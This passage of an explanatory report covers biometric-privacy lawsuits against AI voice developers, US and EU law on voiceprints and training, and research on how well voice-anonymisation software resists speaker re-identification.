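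Deleting the embeddings would not undo the violation, because the company needed the release before obtaining them. Deletion would weaken the claims about keeping and securing voiceprints, so the plaintiffs also argue that the companies still have them. In the suit against ElevenLabs, they say the voiceprints are "encoded in or operationalized through" the models' weights and cannot be deleted on request. They want the court to order the company to destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

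Whether a model's weights could hold a voiceprint for every speaker depends on the number of speakers. Loevy & Loevy estimate that ElevenLabs used hundreds of thousands of speakers and Meta millions. At 192 numbers per voiceprint, 300,000 speakers would need about 58 million numbers, a tenth of the weights in a model the size of w2v-BERT 2.0. Three million speakers would need 576 million, nearly all of the weights. The comparison is rough because a model could store similar voices more compactly. Still, a model of that size is unlikely to hold a separate voiceprint for each of three million people and also be able to produce speech.

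A model may retain more about someone whose speech makes up hundreds of hours of its training data than about someone recorded for ten seconds. Marin might then have a good claim that a model holds her voice, while most of the people she wants to represent would not. That could be a problem in a class action, which works best when the same answer applies to every member.

Experts could test the claim by prompting a model without a sample of the plaintiff's voice and using speaker recognition to compare the output with her recordings. They would then repeat the test with similar speakers who were not in the training data. If the output matched her voice much more often than theirs, the model had probably retained her voice.

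Some musicians have tried something similar with Suno by entering artists' names. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that Suno's newest model allegedly produced accordion-led folk-punk for "Franz Nicolay" and trombone salsa for "Willie Colón". Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics. A match in genre and instruments fits Suno's explanation as well as the musicians', so the results are weak evidence about voices unless the singing also matches.

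The claim about encoding also matters for BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. Google says the ban covers selling or leasing the data itself, not a product whose development used it. Judge Illston's test in *Delgado* is a little broader, because it also covers selling access to a product that incorporates the data. A model with a table of speakers might meet that test, but one that merely learned from people's voices probably would not.

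### Is publishing a recording consent?

The plaintiffs' case is strongest on this point. BIPA makes no exception for voices that people can hear in public. Google accepts in a footnote that the licence musicians give YouTube when they upload songs does not cover the BIPA claim, because BIPA requires a separate and specific release.

Google argues instead that federal copyright law overrides the claim. The musicians gave it the right to use their recordings, and in its view BIPA would let them take that right back. It cites *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), in which a federal appeals court rejected a singer's claim over the use of her voice because her real objection was to the use of a recording.

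The argument has some force if the musicians object only to training on their songs, but less if they can prove that Google measured their voices. Copyright law controls copying and performance, whereas BIPA controls the collection of data about a person's body. The two rights can also belong to different people. A television station may own the copyright in a news report, but the voiceprint would still be the journalist's.

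### Rulings up to December 2026

The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued Suno in August 2026 under BIPA and laws that protect people's names and likenesses. On 24 November they filed a new version of their complaint with 16 more artists, including the Chicks. The next day, in the latest order in these suits, Judge Angel Kelley of the federal court in Boston denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of that filing, according to Houghton. She therefore does not seem to have decided whether the claims are sound, and Suno can presumably challenge the new version.

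In April, Udio asked a judge to dismiss the songwriters' case, arguing that running a website that people in Illinois can use does not give an Illinois court authority over how the company developed its technology. If the judge agrees, he or she will not decide the question about voiceprints in that case.

A California judge has let former radio host David Greene continue his suit against Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to end a case because the allegations would not justify a claim even if true. The judge did not find that Google had copied Greene's voice.

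Google also relies on an April BIPA ruling about photographs. A judge dismissed a claim against Northwestern University and an event-photography company because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the photo-sharing software collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). The decision shows that some judges expect plaintiffs to explain how the software works, which is hard when a model's developer keeps its methods secret.

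The first rulings may conflict because the suits are before different judges. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows that by late May, Harjani had the musicians' suit against Google, April Perry had the journalists' suit against Google, and Steven Seeger had the suits against ElevenLabs and Meta.

### The Texas exemption for AI training

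Since January 2026, Texas's biometric law has not applied to identifiers involved in developing, training, evaluating or offering AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

That law therefore lets a developer in Texas compute embeddings from Anna's podcast, without her consent, to train a text-to-speech model. The exemption probably also covers a voice-cloning model, because a clone is meant to imitate someone, not identify them. This is a large exception to a law that Texas enforces. Loevy & Loevy note that Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle claims under it.

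The exemption does not cover a voice login, which exists to identify people. It is harder to say what happens when a developer trains an embedding network for text-to-speech and later sells the same network to call centres to check callers' identities. Under the law, if a company captures a biometric identifier for AI training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the rules on possession and destruction apply, along with the penalties. If the developer kept Anna's embedding and used it to look for her in calls, those rules would clearly apply. If it had deleted her embedding and sold only the network, the call centres would be using their own callers' voiceprints, and probably nothing of Anna's would remain for the rules to cover.

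### The same training under the GDPR

A European developer who trained on Anna's podcast would need a legal basis under Article 6 whether or not training created a voiceprint, because her recording is personal data. The developer could try to rely on legitimate interests, an option that BIPA does not offer.

Under the purpose reading of Article 9, most of this training would not involve special category data merely because it used voices. A developer who computes embeddings to make a model speak is not trying to recognise anyone, so Article 9 would not require Anna's explicit consent for the embeddings, although BIPA would probably require her written release.

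Training a speaker-embedding network is harder to classify, because the network is trained to pick each speaker out of thousands. The ICO holds that singling someone out can count as identification even without a name, which supports treating the training as processing of special category data. But the developer already knows which speaker each clip comes from and learns nothing about them from the network's output. Training teaches the network to separate voices in general, and the developer deletes the layer that represents the individual training speakers.

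The second argument is better for a network that will only control synthetic speech. It is less convincing when the developer plans to sell speaker recognition, because the project's purpose is then to identify people, even if those people are somebody else's customers. Article 9 refers to identifying "a natural person" and does not require this to be the person whose data trained the system. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a developer of speaker recognition would be safer getting explicit consent from the people whose voices it trains on.

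## Whether a voice dataset can be made anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a hospital could make its patients' recordings anonymous, it could publish them without consent or any other legal basis, and developers could train on them freely. Software can disguise a voice well enough to defeat ordinary speaker recognition, but the disguise often fails against attackers who train their recognition systems on disguised speech, have several clips of each person or know something else about the speakers.

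### The European tests

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The recital gives "singling out" as an example of such means. Replacing names with codes is only pseudonymisation, because anyone with the key can still trace the codes back to people.

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the EDPB, told organisations to check for three risks: singling out, linkability and inference. Suppose a hospital publishes disguised recordings of 500 patients. Singling out means someone can isolate one patient's recordings, even without learning her name. Linkability means someone can connect her recordings with each other or with another source, such as a podcast she appeared on. Inference means someone can deduce something about her, perhaps from slurred speech.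 If a dataset fails any of these checks, its holder has to assess the risk of identification in detail.

Inference is the hardest risk to remove from medical speech because researchers need the signs of illness it contains. But inference does a patient little harm unless someone can also connect the recording to her, so most research on voices concerns the other two risks.

In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal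 opinions. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could realistically identify those people. The SRB still had to tell people at the outset that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them.

The ruling is less useful for voice recordings than for text. Deloitte had little to compare the typed comments with, but anyone who receives a coded recording also receives the speaker's voice and can compare it with named recordings online. The hospital can link its own disguised clips to patients even more easily, by matching the words with the originals. If it publishes the clips, it has to consider what anyone could realistically do with them.

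### The American health-privacy rules

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It gives them two ways to de-identify data. Under the "safe harbor" route, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". They must also not actually know that somebody could use the remaining data to identify a patient. Under the "expert determination" route, a qualified expert must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and document the reasons.

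The safe-harbor list includes voiceprints and full-face photographs but not voice recordings. A hospital could therefore argue, as Meta did in Illinois, that a recording is not a voiceprint. That is risky because the list also covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include a clear voice. The expert route suits audio better. An expert might approve sharing recordings with 20 vetted researchers but not posting the same files online.

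### How software disguises a voice

Voice anonymisation software is meant to make a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words the same. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called B3 that works in three stages.

1. It separates the content from the speaker's traits. If Anna's message goes in, one network produces a phonetic transcript. Other components measure the pitch, loudness and length of each sound and compute a speaker embedding.
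2. It replaces the traits. A network generates an embedding for an artificial voice, which must have a cosine similarity to Anna's below 0.7. The system also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4.
3. It resynthesises the message. A speech synthesiser reads the transcript in the new voice, using the altered pitch and loudness but the original length of each sound.

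Content and voice overlap, so if the first stage describes the content in too much detail, some of Anna's voice comes through. Another system, B5, reduces this leakage by replacing each description with the nearest entry from a fixed set, the same method that is used to make audio tokens. This discards small differences in pronunciation, including some that would identify her.

If the software gave Anna her own substitute voice and used it for all her clips, an attacker could learn to recognise that voice and group the clips. The rules of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for voice-anonymisation systems, therefore required either a new voice for every clip or one voice for everybody.

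None of this removes identifying words. If Anna gives her name and mentions her mortgage, the artificial voice does too.

### Why the attacker should train on disguised speech

The simplest attack compares a clip disguised by software with ordinary recordings of known people. It usually fails, partly because the software has altered only one side of the comparison. An attacker with the same software can run the known recordings through it first, so that both sides have similar distortions.

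In tests of an early system, *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) found equal error rates (EERs) of 47% to 58% for the simple attack, which is no better than guessing. When the attacker disguised the known recordings as well, the rates fell to between 26% and 37%. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports the same drop for every system entered that year, including five that had seemed perfect against the simple attack, with EERs above 50%.

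A stronger attacker also uses the software to disguise a large collection of other people's speech, then trains a new recogniser on it. The recogniser learns which traces of a speaker the software leaves behind. Researchers call this attacker "semi-informed" because he knows the software but not which substitute voice it used for each clip.

Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that a release should count as anonymous only if it would still be safe with the anonymisation code published alongside it. Cryptographers apply the same principle to ciphers. Under this rule, a hospital could not call its recordings anonymous merely because no outsider has its software. The rule is sensible for voices, since many anonymisers are public and the hospital could not recall the recordings if its own software leaked.

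### Results of the VoicePrivacy challenges

Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems to the 2024 challenge, which tested them on audiobook recordings against a semi-informed attacker. Without anonymization, the attacker's equal error rate (EER) was 4.6%. Only six systems raised it to 40% or more, and two of those broke the challenge's rules.

The most private system, with an EER of 49.5%, transcribed the speech and generated new speech from the text. A speech recogniser got 3.75% of the words wrong in this new speech, compared with 1.85% in the original recordings. But software recognised the speaker's emotion just 30.6% of the time, down from 71%. Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%. A call centre that wanted to study customers' anger would have little use for such audio, and somebody who needed only the words could use the transcript instead.

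The team that built this system also entered another that gave up some privacy to keep more emotion. For each clip, it randomly used either the first system's method or one that converts the voice directly. The EER was 41.3%, and the emotion score rose to 47%.

These results depended on one standard attacker, so the organisers then invited teams to build better ones. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks cut the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the standard attacker. A system with an EER of 40% would therefore have fallen to between about 22% and 30%. The strongest systems were much less private than they had seemed, though the organisers' later overview puts their new EERs above 20% in one passage and below 20% in another.

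The 2026 challenge uses an attacker already trained on a large amount of voice-converted speech, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2024, as *LiveAnon* (2026) points out.

*VoxAnon* (Dufour, Magron and Rouvier, 2026) tested three of the challenge's standard anonymisers, including B3 and B5, on celebrity interviews. The recordings came from different videos on dissimilar topics, so attackers could not rely much on repeated words or the sound of a room. The four attackers had equal error rates (EERs) of 18% to 31% on the anonymised speech, compared with 1% to 4% on the original.

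Protection also varied between groups. When the same software disguised the voices, one attacker had an EER of 12% for speakers with American accents and 24% for those with English accents. These figures are rough because each group had only 13 test speakers, but the Americans were the easiest to recognise for all four attackers tested against that software.

### Rhythm, accent and misleading error rates

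Most anonymisers mainly change timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. To find out what else identifies a speaker, Chandra and colleagues used a network trained on speech with artificially altered timbre, so it had to rely more on rhythm, accent and speaking style.

After training on anonymised speech, this network identified the right speaker among 40 people more often than a standard recogniser did for six of the seven anonymisers tested. This may be partly because anonymisers can leave the rhythm of speech intact, as B3 does by keeping the original length of every sound. Rhythm and accent may not explain the whole difference, because the network was also built on a larger speech model. Removing rhythm and accent would make recordings less useful for studying dialects or speech disorders.

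Chandra and colleagues also found an anonymiser that looked safe by its EER but left most speakers easy to identify. The table's last column comes from a standard recogniser trained on the output of each anonymiser. Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 2.5% in the last.

| Speech | EER | Right speaker ranked first among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 57% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 13% |
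| B5 | 34.3% | 8% |
| Random choice between two methods (T8-5) | 40.9% | 5% |
| Neural audio codec (T10-2) | 40.8% | 69% |

The researchers suspect that T10-2 resynthesised the known recordings in the speakers' own voices while disguising the test recordings properly. The official test compared one set with the other, so the mismatch made the system appear to protect privacy. Mixing the two sets exposed the problem. An organisation buying an anonymiser should therefore check how the seller measured the error rate and repeat the test on its own recordings.

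### Measuring linkability

European law is concerned with whether someone can find or isolate a particular person, so none of its tests corresponds to the EER. In 2025 Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues developed measures of linkability and singling out for voices. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, these measures show larger remaining risks than the EER suggests.

Linkability is the share of searches in which a disguised clip matches its own speaker better than anyone else in the pool. Dufour and colleagues measured it for each of 4,949 speakers from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' speech. They searched pools of 21 to 22,024 people in 18 settings, which combined two anonymisers, three semi-informed attackers, and one, three or five clips from each speaker. They ran 55 searches per speaker in each setting.

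The attackers almost never found most speakers when they had one clip, but they found most speakers in all 55 searches when they had five. A risk assessment based on single clips could be badly wrong for a dataset with many clips of each person. Speakers in this test had contributed an average of about 200 clips each.

The researchers also asked whether some people are always easy to find. They counted a speaker as easy to link in a given setting if the speaker's score was roughly in the top quarter. Only five speakers were easy to link in all 18 settings, but 87% were easy to link in at least one. 166 speakers were among the hardest to link in every setting, and 92% were among the hardest in at least one. Changing the anonymiser or the number of clips affected which speakers were easy or hard to link more than changing the attacker did.

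More than these five people were at risk. "Easy" compares speakers with each other, and with five clips the attackers could find most of them. A hospital cannot protect its patients by removing a few unusually recognisable voices, because a different attack would expose different people.

The experiment may overstate the risk from an attacker whose known recordings come from podcasts. All the known and disguised clips came from Common Voice, so a person's clips often share a microphone or a style of reading aloud. Matching a volunteer's disguised clip with a podcast interview would probably be harder.

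### Singling out and side information

Singling out is harder to measure, because an attacker can isolate somebody by luck. Suppose a rule, such as "sounds at least this similar to the clip I have", matches each person in a dataset with probability w. If the dataset has n people, the chance that the rule matches exactly one of them is:

n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of isolating exactly one person is highest when w is 1/n, so that the rule matches one person on average. For a large dataset, that chance is about 37%, so an attack on voices has to succeed more often than that to show that the voices contributed anything.

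In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026), Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues examined how much an attacker gains from knowing where speakers live. No public dataset pairs voices with detailed addresses, so they gave Common Voice speakers made-up locations in Rutland, a small English county, following the pattern of the 2021 census. They disguised the speech with B1, an older anonymiser, and tested it against a semi-informed attacker with one clip per person. The table shows the results for 12,800 speakers.

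| What the attacker knows besides the voice | Average number of people left to compare | Isolation by chance | Isolation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Large census area | 2,583 | 0.368 | 0.419 |
| Medium census area | 540 | 0.368 | 0.493 |
| Smallest census area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 |
| Smallest census area, and that the person lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 |

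From the voice alone, the attacker did barely better than chance. With the most detailed information about the speakers, isolation was 0.340 above chance, because small differences between disguised voices are more useful when there are only 24 people to compare. Recordings that seem anonymous in an audio-only test can therefore fail when the attacker also has information about the speakers. Even knowing the locations of 10% of the speakers raised the risk, mostly for those 10%.

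More speech had a similar effect without side information. Among 3,200 speakers, isolation rose from 0.42 with one clip to 0.55 with three and 0.95 with 30.

The score counts any single match, so it does not show how often the attacker isolated the right person. The locations are also artificial, which probably understates the danger of publishing them. About 41,000 people live in Rutland, so placing 12,800 speakers there leaves many candidates in each census area. If the same number of volunteers were spread across England, most would be the only volunteer in their smallest census area, and their location would isolate them without any voice analysis.

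### Open release and promises not to identify anyone

Volunteers read sentences aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice dataset, and Mozilla publishes the recordings without disguising the voices, for anyone to use. It replaces each contributor's name with a code and includes age, gender and accent if the contributor gave them. People who download the data must agree not to try to identify the speakers.

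The scripted sentences reveal little about the people who read them, and Thiombiano and colleagues note that there is no public list of identities to match the codes against. But the codes group each person's clips, and that grouping helped the attackers in Dufour and colleagues' experiment. Developers need to avoid testing a model on the people it was trained on, but a publisher could make that possible without individual codes by dividing the speakers into a few large groups.

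The promise not to identify anyone deters honest users and gives Mozilla grounds to act against those who break it, but it does not bind somebody who gets a copy from a third party. It also does not necessarily make the data anonymous under European law. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice said that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it is practically impossible. A contract is weaker than a legal prohibition, especially when anyone can accept it with a click.

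### Spectrograms and features instead of audio

Bridge2AI-Voice, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), collects speech linked to health information. Its first release covered 306 participants and contained spectrograms and other acoustic measurements, but no audio. Users had to sign an agreement, and the project kept the recordings under stricter control.

Leaving out the audio prevents casual listening but does not make a detailed spectrogram anonymous, since software like Shi and colleagues' can turn it back into speech. Bridge2AI's spectrograms may be easier or harder to convert, but they must preserve much of the sound to be useful for detecting disease. Cohen and colleagues argue that rules on anonymity should depend on what information a release contains, not on its format. By that standard, the signed agreement probably protects Bridge2AI's participants more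 than the missing audio does.

Some voice features are much safer to publish than others. A speaker embedding is among the riskiest. A participant's average pitch is much less revealing, but it is also of little use for training most models. A table of average pitch by age group, calculated from thousands of people, is safer still.

To tell these cases apart, Cohen and colleagues propose that a release does not relate to a person if it would be almost the same without her data. Removing one woman from the thousands behind the table would hardly change it, but removing her from a set of disguised recordings would remove every clip made from her speech. Under this test, no collection with a disguised copy of each original recording would be anonymous, however good the software. The proposed test is stricter than Recital 26, under which data can be anonymous even if identification is possible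 but unlikely.

### Synthetic replacement

An organisation can publish a synthetic version of a whole dataset instead of disguising speech for one purpose. In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) made seven such versions of a YouTube collection with 1.29 million clips from 1,511 speakers. They measured privacy by using 30 synthetic clips per speaker to search for the right person among 1,000. To measure usefulness, they trained a speaker recogniser on each version and tested it on VoxCeleb. The table shows the original and three of the synthetic versions.

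| Version | Right speaker found | EER of a recogniser trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 100% | 4.75% |
| Each voice replaced by a blend of four others | 17.5% | 8.86% |
| Each speaker embedding transformed into a new one | 2.5% | 12.40% |
| Text read by a synthesiser steered away from the speaker's voice | 1.0% | 44.71% |

The last version protected people best but was almost useless for training a speaker recogniser, because anonymisation had made its speakers too similar. Speech-to-text software relies less on differences between speakers, so its developers might lose less.

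The privacy figures are probably too optimistic. The attacker compared synthetic clips with original recordings, using a recogniser trained on ordinary speech. This simple attack made early anonymisers look perfect, but here it still found the right speaker in the second synthetic version 25 times as often as guessing would. The researchers also kept the background sounds in all seven versions to make them realistic, so a station announcement behind a speaker could still reveal where she was.

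### Controlled access

Restricting access to recordings can protect people whose voices software cannot safely disguise. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) assembles 61 collections in 17 languages for research on dysarthria, which is speech impaired by a neurological injury or disease. It includes 2,057 people with impaired speech but does not release any audio.

Their access model has three tiers. They plan to publish a register that describes each collection. Researchers who want recordings must apply to the organisation that holds them. The team may later release models and measurements derived from the speech, if the original agreements allow it and tests show that the models do not reproduce training recordings.

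The team had little choice about the audio because 19 of the 31 collections that include impaired speech forbid redistribution, and those 19 hold 86% of the impaired speakers. The consent form for one openly licensed collection allows only the training of speech recognisers, so a licence may permit more than the participants agreed to.

If software changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, timing and articulation, the CANDOR team treats the result as the original recording, with all the same restrictions. Otherwise, anyone could escape the licence by running the files through a voice converter. This is the team's own policy rather than an interpretation of the law, but it fits the evidence that rhythm and accent survive such software.

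Four of the collections each contain only one speaker. The team tested three of them with the method that Wiepert and colleagues used, searching for each speaker among about 2,300 people. No more than 14% of the matches were right for two of the speakers, compared with 82% for the third. The researchers could not tell whether the third speaker's voice or the recording equipment caused the higher rate.

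Documentation can identify such a person without any search. If a paper gives the country, illness, clinic and date for a collection with one participant, anyone with the clinic's patient list can work out who the participant is. CANDOR therefore publishes only the language and type of illness, and restricts access to the other details in the same way as the audio.

Recordings under controlled access usually remain personal data, at least for the organisation that holds them, so the GDPR still applies. But controlled access lets the organisation check why someone wants the data, supply only the clips they need and refuse new requests if a better attack appears. Some organisations let researchers analyse recordings on the organisation's own computers without downloading them. After an open release, the organisation cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and attackers can try each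 new recogniser on them.
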